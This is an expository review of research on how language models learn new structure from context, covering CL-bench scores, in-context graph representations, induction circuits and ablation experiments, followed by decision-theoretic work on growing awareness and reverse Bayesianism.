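Newer models have the same difficulty on CL-bench Life, a companion benchmark of 405 tasks built from chats, activity logs and document histories. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who pastes in fifty chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. When the user later asked which moves would have been better, all four models tested answered in chess notation, failing to apply a rule that was simple and entirely familiar.

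Qi and colleagues' remedy also begins by listing what the answer needs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with and without such a step.

| Benchmark | Model | Answering directly | Listing requirements first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| CL-bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 22.3 |
| CL-bench Life | Kimi K3 | 19.0 | 24.7 |
| CL-bench Life | Grok 4.7 | 17.5 | 28.4 |
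| CL-bench Life | GPT-6-Luna | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| CL-bench Life | GLM-5 | 9.9 | 14.3 |

In October 2026, Qi and colleagues still cited 28.1 per cent as the best result on CL-bench itself. The model that achieved it was about a year old by then, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The scores also depend on the grader. Those in the table all come from evaluations designed around GPT-5.1 as the grader, or a close variant of that procedure. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the grader, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 3.7 per cent of CL-bench tasks and a Gemini Pro model solved 6.6 per cent. It suggests that stricter grading may partly explain these low scores.

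Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) try to separate the possible causes of failure more fully in *CLBench-V*, a benchmark that uses documents combining text and images. They distinguish between finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. Calculating a company's return on equity from its annual report counts as applying new information, because the formula is standard and only the figures are new. Following rules defined in the document counts as learning new knowledge. The best overall score among six models was 0.28 out of 1, and the model that was best at applying new information was not the best at learning new knowledge.

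Even that last group counts something as new if the document supplies it, whether or not the model could already represent it. For a model trained on the web, researchers may never be able to determine this from answers alone, which is one reason to examine what happens inside a model when a prompt gives familiar words an unfamiliar structure.

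## Do a model's internal representations reorganise to fit a new structure?

A language model has read words such as "apple" and "bird" many times, so an experimenter can relate them in a new way and observe what changes inside the model. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 familiar words at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk over the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. The prompt contained only the words visited, in order, such as "apple bird milk sand".

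They call the task graph tracing. A graph is a set of points, or nodes, with links between some of them. The model has to predict a word linked to the last one in the list. Park and colleagues also placed words on rings and on hexagonal lattices, which look like honeycombs. For the rings, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

### From a list of words to a map

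Llama-3.1-8B passes a prompt through 32 layers. After each layer, every word in the prompt has an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers that later layers use. Each layer adjusts this list using the words that came earlier, so "apple" has a slightly different activation each time it occurs. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 words of the prompt, which gave them one point per word in 4,096-dimensional space.

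They plotted these points in two dimensions using principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. The calculation doesn't use the graph, so it doesn't force words that are neighbours in the graph to appear close together.

With a short prompt, the picture did not show the grid. As the prompt grew, the points formed a slightly distorted grid, with each word near the words it was linked to. The effect was clearest in later layers. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected from their usual meanings, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, which matched their places on the ring. Park and colleagues call such patterns in-context representations because they reflect the role the prompt gives a word.

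Shai and colleagues found that a transformer's activations also mirrored a hidden structure, but that structure had generated all of the transformer's training data. The 16 words here almost certainly never appeared in this arrangement in Llama's training text.

### Dirichlet energy

Flat pictures of high-dimensional data can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured how well the activations fit the graph. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between linked words:

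E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ × ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The sum includes both (i, j) and (j, i), so it counts every link twice. Low energy means linked words have similar activations.

Suppose three words form a path, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If apple is at 0, car at 4 and bird at 1, the energy is 2 × (4² + 3²) = 50. If apple, car and bird move to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4.

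| Arrangement | Apple | Car | Bird | Energy | Energy ÷ squared distances between all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.96 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| First arrangement, shrunk to a fifth | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.96 |

The third row shows a weakness of the raw measure. Shrinking every distance lowers the energy without making the arrangement fit the path better, and putting all the words at one point would reduce it to zero. Dividing by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, linked or not, corrects for this. For this path, the ratio is lowest, at one third, when the words are evenly spaced in the right order. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy never fell to zero, and standardising the activations gave similar but noisier results.

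The example also shows why low energy produces a map. If the points have to stay spread out, the arrangement with the least energy places linked words side by side. Park and colleagues prove that when activations minimise the energy under such a condition, their first two principal components are the coordinates mathematicians often use to draw a graph on a plane. The measured components matched these coordinates closely for the grid and the ring (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but less well for the hexagonal lattice (about 0.75).

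Park and colleagues suggest that the model runs an implicit search for a low-energy arrangement. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025), written by two of the same researchers and a third, instead explains the fall in energy as a side effect of repeated averaging. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions, partly mixes a word's activation with those of its neighbours in the graph. Suppose each word in the first arrangement moves halfway towards the average position of its neighbours. Apple moves from 0 to 2, car from 4 to 2.25 and bird from 1 to 2.5. After one round, the words are evenly spaced in the right order.

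This account explains why a word's ordinary meaning can fade. Over successive layers, differences between words cancel out unless they vary smoothly across the graph. The differences that survive keep the energy above zero. The proof takes the attention pattern as given, and Yang and colleagues report that the types of connection they assume cover more than 70 per cent of the attention in the real model.

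They also tested a prediction of the theory by making 1 per cent of the steps in a walk jump to a random word. With enough context, the model's predictions consistently followed real links. But copying earlier pairs in proportion to their frequency would also favour the real links, because any particular false pair is rare.

### How much context does the model need?

Park and colleagues scored predictions by adding up the probabilities the model gave to all valid next words. If the last word is "car" and its neighbours are "apple" and "bird", the score is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". This score rose slowly at first and then much faster. Across the models and graphs they tested, including smaller Llama and Gemma models, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the score began its rapid rise. They take this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can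 make valid predictions. The order fits that reading, but having more context could also have caused each change separately.

A model could also score well by remembering which words had followed the current one. For a graph with n words, Park and colleagues estimate the chance that the current word has already appeared among l earlier words as

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)^l

A perfect copier would be right whenever the word had already appeared. With 16 distinct words, its accuracy would be about 96 per cent after 50 words of context. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduced the grid result and argues that copying circuits can explain it. But the actual model learns much more slowly than a perfect copier, with a reported accuracy of about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 words.

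Neither this formula nor a version that requires two earlier appearances fits the measured curves, so the model is not copying perfectly after one or two appearances of a pair. It could still be copying unreliably and improving as pairs recur, particularly as it was generally less accurate than the copier on hexagonal lattices too.

Larger graphs need more context. Park and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each accuracy curve and took the point where they met as the start of the fast phase. On square grids, this point followed a power law in grid size, so each doubling of the size multiplied the required context by about the same factor.

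They suggest an analogy with percolation, in which separate nodes gain links one at a time until most of them suddenly form one connected piece. Before then, an arrangement can have zero energy by placing all the nodes of each piece at a single point, which reveals nothing about the layout within the pieces. They call the analogy loose because testing it would require graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

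### When the words already have an order

The days of the week are a harder test than unrelated words, because language models already represent the days in a circle that follows the calendar. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a shuffled order, with no consecutive days next to each other, and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from the ring.

The calendar circle stayed in the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell. Early in the prompt, the model's predictions followed the ordinary week. That tendency dropped quickly, and with more pairs the predictions began to follow the new ring.

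The prompt therefore added a new structure without erasing the old one, even though the model's predictions followed the new one. An earlier version of the work, *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, likewise describes the model as overriding a word's prior meaning by building a representation in other dimensions. Old meanings that seem to have disappeared from the two-dimensional plots for unrelated words may also still be present in components that the plots leave out.

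### Other models and hidden grids

The basic effect has replicated well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found it in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, using grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. As the prompts got longer, normalised energy generally fell and distances between activations matched distances on the graph more closely. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early and then deteriorated.

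*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models on walks of only 48 to 80 steps. A linear read-out, trained to tell from two words' activations whether the words were linked, did clearly better than chance on all five graphs, which included a triangular grid and a grid whose opposite edges join. Adding worked examples from other graphs moved the structure into different directions of the activation space but did not make it easier to recover.

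Most of these graphs have a link for every pair of words that occurs together, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the graph or only memorised the pairs. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, used a hidden grid to distinguish the two. Each of its 16 nodes stood for four words, and every visit to a node produced one of the four at random. They left certain pairs of words from linked nodes out of the prompt, then tested whether Gemma 2 would predict them.

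The model gave words from linked nodes higher scores than words from unlinked ones, even for pairs that had never occurred together in the prompt, though the difference was smaller than for pairs that had. Exact copying of pairs cannot produce this result. But the four words at each node came from one category, such as animals or foods. If "dog" had been followed by "bread", the model could give "bread" a higher score after "cat" because it already treated dogs and cats as similar. The experiment is good evidence that the model generalises beyond the pairs in the prompt, but that generalisation may depend on categories learned in pretraining.

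### Meaning as a role

Park and colleagues conclude that a model can give words meanings specified entirely in context. They connect this with conceptual role semantics, the philosophical view that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's cognitive life, including perception, thought and decision-making (Block, 1998, *Semantics, conceptual role*). On this view, for example, having the concept "vixen" means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Conceptual Role Semantics*).

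Block's example of physics students is closer to the grid. They learn "force" and "mass" together, by using them to solve problems, rather than from definitions in more basic terms. Similarly, a random walk never defines "apple", and the word's place on the grid consists only of its links to other words. If meaning is a role in a network of this kind, changing the links could change the meaning.

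But in this theory, meaning depends on more than links between words. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, includes a concept's part in perception, reasoning and action, as well as its relations to things in the world. Block adds that the role covers what a thought would do in other circumstances. In graph tracing, "apple" only precedes and follows certain words, and Lepori and colleagues found that models struggle to use the new structure for anything else. The calendar circle also remained when the prompt gave the days of the week a new order. It therefore seems safer to say that a word gains an additional, narrow role for the length of the prompt than to say that its meaning changes.

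### Was the grid already among the hypotheses?

Even a narrow new role seems to challenge the selection reading, which assumes a fixed stock of concepts. There are about 2.6 trillion ways to place 16 words on a four-by-four grid, counting rotations and mirror images as the same arrangement. The model cannot have stored a separate concept for each during pretraining, yet its activations came to fit whichever arrangement the experimenters had drawn. The change also occurred inside the model, so it is harder to dismiss as a familiar answer in an unfamiliar setting.

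A Bayesian can reply that the model would not need a stored concept for each arrangement if it had learned in pretraining, more generally, that words in a list may name the nodes of a graph and that successive words may be neighbours. Web text contains plenty of route descriptions, family trees, game boards and tables. A prior over graphs would then give every arrangement a little probability, and the model would infer from the walk which one applies.

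The prior probabilities need not be too small for the prompt to overcome. A reasoner who knew the words lay on a four-by-four grid, and considered all arrangements equally likely, would give the correct one a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹. By Zhang and colleagues' bound, this would add at most 0.03 bits per word to the reasoner's average prediction loss over a prompt of 1,400 words. If the reasoner allowed any set of links among the 16 words, there would be 2¹²⁰ possible graphs, but the added loss would still be at most 0.09 bits per word.

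Llama-3.1-8B falls far short of this ideal. A model that still gives a tenth of its probability to invalid words after 1,000 words loses at least 0.15 bits per word. A low prior for graphs in general could explain a slow start, but an ideal reasoner would make almost no such errors by then. The reply therefore describes, at best, the model's hypotheses and only roughly how it updates them.

Some evidence suggests that models do learn a general way of attaching names to structures. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, and Eve's link to Daisy did not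 carry over.

The activations thus seem to combine a name with a separate code for its role. Larger models also answered the questions correctly when the names were random three-letter strings. A model might do this if it had learned in pretraining that any name can fill a role. But families and rankings are familiar structures, and the prompts stated the relations in words, so the model didn't have to infer them as it would from a random walk. Qin and colleagues also found that the models mostly stored separate links and combined them when a question required it, with little sign of one overall map.

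*In-Context Algebra* (2025) shows that training can teach this kind of flexibility from scratch. It trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for an element of an algebraic system, and a token's meaning stayed fixed only within a single sequence. Because memorising those meanings didn't help with the next sequence, the networks learned general strategies, such as recognising which token leaves the others unchanged. A network given new token meanings therefore applies a skill that its training rewarded.

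In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) test the more specific Bayesian idea that models favour simpler graphs. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring. When both graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportions, the principal components of the model's representations showed both structures at once, in separate directions. This resembles a reasoner considering two hypotheses at the same time.

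They also fitted a formula in which a graph's prior probability falls as its description gets longer. The description is 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fit gave the grid a lower prior probability, as a penalty for complexity would predict. But with only two graphs, the fit can't distinguish such a penalty from anything else that makes the grid harder to learn, such as having more links to observe. Their normalised energy for the ring rose slightly with context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although the ring became visible in the picture.

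If pretraining had given the model an internal grid for placing words, the map should occupy roughly the same directions in every prompt. Ransome tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* while replicating the result on Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were similar across walks when the words and their places on the grid stayed the same, but barely related when the same words moved to new places.

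That is evidence against a stored grid template in this model, at least in the components pictured. It doesn't refute the Bayesian reply, because a prior over graphs concerns which structures the model can infer, and a network could build the map for each one in different directions. The model builds a new map for each prompt, but the procedure for building it is already in the weights.

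## Does the model use the reorganised representations?

Park and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B arranges its activations like the grid and then uses this map to predict the next word. In the 2026 ICLR Blogposts article, Andy Arditi offers a simpler explanation, in which the model looks up which words followed the current one earlier in the prompt and the map is a by-product of how it does this.

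### Recalling which word came next

Each attention step in a transformer consists of several heads, separate units that copy information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one. An induction circuit combines two kinds of head, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed it as a general source of in-context learning. Suppose a walk begins "apple bird milk" and later returns to "apple". The circuit then works as follows:

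1. At "bird", a previous-token head copies information from the position just before it. The activation at "bird" now records that "apple" came first.
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head searches for positions whose activations record a preceding "apple", and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" to the current position, which makes "bird" more probable as the next word.

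*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that these two kinds of head are enough in a small two-layer model, but that larger models use a more complex mechanism.

Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours on the grid, so any word that followed "apple" before is a valid next word now. If "house" has also followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability between "bird" and "house". The 4-by-4 grid has 48 ordered pairs of neighbours. A walk of 1,400 words contains each pair about 29 times, so by then recalling pairs is enough to find every valid next word.

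A predictor of this kind can trace an unfamiliar grid without any hypothesis about grids, so the model's success at this task is weak evidence that it gained a new hypothesis from the prompt.

### Switching off attention heads

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B 32 random tokens followed by the same 32. Induction heads stand out on this sequence because, in the second half, they attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. Previous-token heads attend to the position just before. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on each pattern, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero while the model traced the 4-by-4 grid. Accuracy is again the total probability on valid next words.

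| Heads switched off | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 90 |
| 32 random heads | about 85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30 |

Guessing at random among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 19 per cent, since a word has three neighbours on average. Removing random heads had little effect, so the other losses probably don't come from general damage to the model. Without the top induction heads, accuracy still rose as the prompt got longer, perhaps because weaker induction heads remained, but it stopped rising without the top previous-token heads.

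When Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads, accuracy fell to 40 per cent, but the grid was still visible in the principal components. A clear map is therefore not enough for accurate predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid pattern, but this result is less informative because the removal damages both the map and the copying circuit.

### How mixing neighbours draws a grid

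Previous-token heads could create the map without any search for structure. They add information about the preceding word to the activation of the current one, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's activation then contains the word itself plus a blend of its neighbours. Arditi modelled this with one random vector eᵢ for each word and a single round of mixing:

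new eᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i)

A ring of four words, apple–car–bird–sand–apple, shows the effect. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so each word can start on its own axis.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Car | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| Bird | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) |
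| Sand | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) |

Before mixing, every pair of words is the same distance apart, √2, so the vectors contain no information about the ring. After mixing, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite words are still √2 apart, so the four points form a square with neighbours at adjacent corners. In Arditi's simulation, one round of mixing turned 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each into a recognisable 4-by-4 grid.

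Individual activations in Llama also fit this explanation. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average position of "math" and that of the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

Arditi points out that the simulation is much simpler than the model. A real head transforms the information it copies and can pass on only part of it, and Llama has many heads in each of 32 layers. The simulation also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

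Yang and colleagues' theory may explain the delay. In their theory, the activations of a given word within one layer approach a common vector as the prompt gets longer. The remaining difference at position k is at most a constant divided by √k, so halving this limit takes a prompt four times as long. The activations also settle from layer to layer, as these common vectors are averaged over neighbours. Early in a prompt there is little to average, because after 50 words each word on the grid has occurred only about three times, and some of its neighbours may not have come before it yet.

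In Llama, Yang and colleagues found that the two patterns that vary most smoothly over the grid grew stronger across layers while the total energy fell, as their theory predicts. The theory also explains why words near the edge of the map crowd together: attention gives more weight to words that occur more often. But the main theorem concerns the limit where prompt length and the number of layers go to infinity, and it does not predict how many words a 32-layer model needs before the grid appears.

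### Does the map affect predictions?

Later layers could use the map even if it arose as a by-product. Park and colleagues tested whether they do by changing the last word's coordinates on the map to those of another word. When they changed two principal components on the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 57 per cent of the time. This rose to 68 per cent with three components, compared with 16 or 17 per cent when they changed nothing or used a random vector. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

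Ransome instead removed the map by deleting the three dimensions that captured most of it across ten walks with the same arrangement of words. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting three random dimensions left it at 89.7. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the map as well reduced it to 20, barely above guessing. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model.

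An induction circuit that copies from earlier text could also explain both results. Each word has its own place on the map, so its coordinates also help to identify it. If a researcher gives "apple" the coordinates of "sand", later layers may treat the word as "sand", and an induction circuit would then copy what followed "sand". Deleting the coordinates would similarly make the words harder to tell apart, and copying depends on telling them apart. Ransome's random dimensions are a weak control for this, because three random directions out of 4,096 probably contain very little of the difference between words.

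Kowalyshyn and colleagues transferred activations between two prompts, one containing a walk on a grid and the other a walk on a ring, both ending in the same word. Replacing the ring prompt's activation at that word with the grid prompt's shifted the model's preference towards grid neighbours, by 60 per cent of the full difference at layer 16 and 99 per cent at layer 30. The layer 30 result is unsurprising, because an activation so close to the output already contains most of the prediction, however the model arrived at it.

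In late layers, the transfer also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than copy. But the 1,400-word grid prompt almost certainly included those pairs, so the model could have copied the neighbours from that prompt before the transfer.

They also added five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to the final activation of new ring prompts. This moved the preference 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same size and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. It was harder to raise the probability of particular neighbours that the ring prompt had not shown. They conclude that copying circuits and a representation of the overall structure work together.

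Copying seems to explain most of the model's accuracy at tracing a grid. The map may add something, but the evidence does not clearly separate a word's place on the grid from its identity. A better test is a task that requires the map and cannot be solved by recalling pairs.

### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues designed such a task. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert in that context if a researcher can read it from the activations but the model does not use it. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. Ransome's result, taken at face value, would mean the map is deployable for continuing the walk, but not necessarily for anything else.

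Their first experiment used the same Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models and graphs as their replication and varied only when the model had to answer. In one version, the model's reply began with the walk, so the model could continue it immediately. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second.

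The maps were about equally good in both versions, if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message. Extending the prompts to a constant 1,500 words did not help. An induction circuit would explain the gap. When the model continues the walk directly, the latest token is a word on the grid, and the circuit can look up what followed it earlier. When the walk is in the user's message, several formatting tokens separate the walk's last word from the answer, so the model first has to find that word again.

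In the second experiment, the model had to apply a spatial rule to the grid. The prompt contained a walk, then pairs of words that illustrated the rule, and finally the word to apply it to. For example, if "car" is directly below "apple" and "bird" is directly below "car", a rule of moving two steps down pairs "apple" with "bird". These two words are never next to each other in the walk, so the model cannot find the answer by recalling neighbouring pairs. One-step rules are easier because the correct word is always a neighbour.

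On the 4-by-4 grid, the open models answered correctly about 40 per cent of the time for both one-step and two-step rules, only slightly better than guessing. For a one-step rule, picking a random neighbour gives 33 per cent. The two-step rule pairs the eight words in the top half of the grid with the eight in the bottom half. Lepori and colleagues gave six examples, which use twelve of these words, and the question uses a thirteenth. Picking at random from the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

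To test whether the models had failed because they could not learn the rule from the examples, Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. The main difficulty was therefore using a layout that the model had to infer from the walk. The activations also suggest this, because words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk.

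### Reasoning models and the same rule

Models that write out their reasoning might not need a map in their activations, since they can rebuild the layout in text. A walk of 1,500 words contains practically every link, and the examples show the direction of the rule. Lepori and colleagues gave walks of this length to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, four reasoning models from 2025. Some did markedly better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

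Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When Lepori and colleagues asked what structure had produced a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Stating the grid's size in the prompt also improved accuracy on the rules, but didn't make it perfect. The models therefore seem to struggle mainly with working out which word goes where.

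Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but Flash sometimes did much better with none. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash's internal representations were more accurate than its text, and that without written reasoning it had to rely on them. They could not examine those representations, and much stronger models have appeared since, so we can infer little from these results about the best models of late 2026.

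### Learning to use the map from other grids

A newer study suggests that whether a model uses its map depends on the prompt. Matsutani and colleagues gave models the two-step task after up to 32 worked demonstrations. Each demonstration had its own walk, rule examples and answer, and the words were in different places each time. They excluded questions whose answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the question word in the walk, to rule out a simple form of copying.

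Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations for three Qwen3 models on all five graphs, then levelled off. Models from other families also improved, and demonstrations helped even when they came from a differently shaped graph. Lepori and colleagues had little success with a similar experiment, but they used only three walks, all with the words in the same places.

Since the demonstrations did not improve the map, Matsutani and colleagues tested whether they made the models use it more. They erased information about links from the activations of words in the walk. As a control, they removed equally large amounts in random directions, which is a fairer comparison than Ransome's. Erasing the link information reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and this difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. With demonstrations, the models also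 attended relatively more to the walk when answering.

Some of the improvement may come from shortcuts. Demonstrations could teach a model that the answer is never a word from the rule examples, which leaves only three candidates on the 4-by-4 grid. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that this elimination contributes. But it hardly depends on the links between words in the walk, so it does not easily explain the erasure result. The model thus seems to have left the map partly unused without demonstrations and to have made more use of it with them.

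### Where word pairs are not enough

Some tasks can't be solved by recalling word pairs but can still be solved by copying. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell's next value depends on the current values around it. Every sequence followed an unknown local rule. Writing the grid out as a single line of tokens separated cells that had been neighbours, so the previous token was of little use.

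Kazemian and colleagues describe a two-layer circuit that solves this problem. The first layer gathers the values of the relevant neighbouring cells, and the second finds earlier places where the same combination occurred. Attention patterns and read-outs from the trained networks matched this description. Copying can therefore work with patterns much more complex than a pair of words, although these networks, unlike language models, were trained on cellular automata.

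Exact matching also works only for combinations that have already occurred. A rule that depends on nine cells with two possible values each has 512 combinations, and to predict correctly when one first occurs, a model has to infer something about the rule itself. The hidden-grid experiment by Hosseini and colleagues came closer to testing this, but familiar word categories may have helped the model.

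Reversed pairs would be a simple further test. If the prompt contains "house apple" but never "apple house", the model can't predict "house" after "apple" by copying an earlier pair. It should still give "house" a high probability if it has inferred that the link runs both ways. Success would show that the model uses a relation it inferred from the prompt, though it may have learned the idea of a two-way link in pretraining.

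## How does growing awareness differ from updating on evidence?

A reasoner who arrives at an unfamiliar idea may have given it a little probability all along, or may never have considered it before. Decision theorists and philosophers have worked out this difference mostly for human reasoners. They represent the propositions a person considers as an algebra, a set that contains the negation of each of its members and the "and" and "or" of any two. A function P gives each member a probability. When the person learns that A is true, conditioning on A replaces the probability of every member B with

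P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

Every proposition in this formula already belongs to the algebra. Conditioning changes the probabilities of propositions in the algebra, sometimes to zero, but never adds new ones. Growing awareness replaces the algebra with a larger one.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of a person wondering what film the local cinema is showing tonight. The person thinks it may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If the person then realises that it could also be a drama, there are six. This is expansion, because the original four left out some of the options. If the person instead realises that the language may be easy or difficult, each of the four possibilities splits in two. This is refinement, because the new distinction falls within the old possibilities.

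Steele and Stefánsson define expansion and refinement using a finite set X of basic propositions, such as "French" and "thriller", which contain no "and", "or" or "not". A possibility assigns true or false to each basic proposition, and the person discards combinations that seem inconsistent, such as a film that is both a thriller and a comedy. Awareness grows when X gains members. Expansion adds possibilities with no more true propositions than the existing ones, such as "French, drama". Refinement adds true propositions to at least some existing possibilities, so that "French, thriller" becomes "French, thriller, easy" and "French, thriller, difficult". Awareness can grow in both ways at once.

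### Unlikely, ruled out or never considered

Suppose the cinema-goer gives a drama a probability of 1 per cent, then sees a poster that is 99 times as likely if the film is a drama as if it is not. Conditioning on the poster raises the probability to 50 per cent. If the cinema-goer had considered a drama and given it a probability of zero, the poster would leave that probability at zero. If the cinema-goer had never thought of a drama, there would be no probability to update and no likelihood of the poster given a drama.

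*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), separates expansion from refinement by building states from actions and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each action would have, so two actions and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. Expansion occurs when a third consequence is discovered, which adds five states for a total of 3² = 9. Refinement occurs when a third action is discovered instead, which splits each of the original four states in two and gives 2³ = 8.

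In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, Columbus could have anticipated shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent, which was a new consequence. The invention of sound recording added a new action. In their yellow fever example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried the fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew of both the bowls and the fever, but gave no weight to a connection between them. Karni and Vierø treat this connection as a conceivable state with a probability of zero, so discovering it, unlike the other two discoveries, does not enlarge the space of conceivable states. Conditioning still cannot account for the discovery, because it cannot raise a probability from zero.

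### Keeping the old ratios

Once the algebra has grown, the person needs probabilities for its new members and may need to revise the old ones. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If a thriller had a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, and the person then gives a drama 0.2, the other two shrink to 0.48 and 0.32, so a thriller is still 1.5 times as probable as a comedy. The rule reverses Bayesian conditioning, since conditioning on "not a drama" would restore the original 0.6 and 0.4.

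Karni and Vierø derive the rule that old states keep their relative probabilities from assumptions about choice. They assume that at every level of awareness, a person maximises expected utility and has the same preferences among lotteries with known odds. They also assume that when new states are added, the person's ranking of two bets doesn't change if both pay the same in every new state. For example, suppose someone gives a film a 0.6 probability of being a thriller and 0.4 of being a comedy, and values money in proportion to its amount. They prefer £10 if it is a thriller to £14 if it is a comedy, since 0.6 × 10 is more than 0.4 × 14. After realising that the film could also be a drama, they should still prefer the first bet if both bets pay the same for a drama. Because this holds whatever the payoffs are, the ratio of the two probabilities has to stay the same. A similar assumption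 gives the rule for refinement, where an old state is split into parts whose probabilities add up to the probability it had before.

The reasoner who added the 0.2 coin after ten flips followed this rule. The fair coin's probability fell from 0.998 to 0.127, but its ratio to the 0.8 coin's probability did not change. The rule does not determine how much probability the new coin should get, which was 0.87 in this case. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either.

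Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model so that discovering a new consequence can also reduce the probability of some old states to zero.

### When the ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility is relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, a woman who said she would be working late enters the house of her partner's best friend. The partner sees this and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to the partner. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

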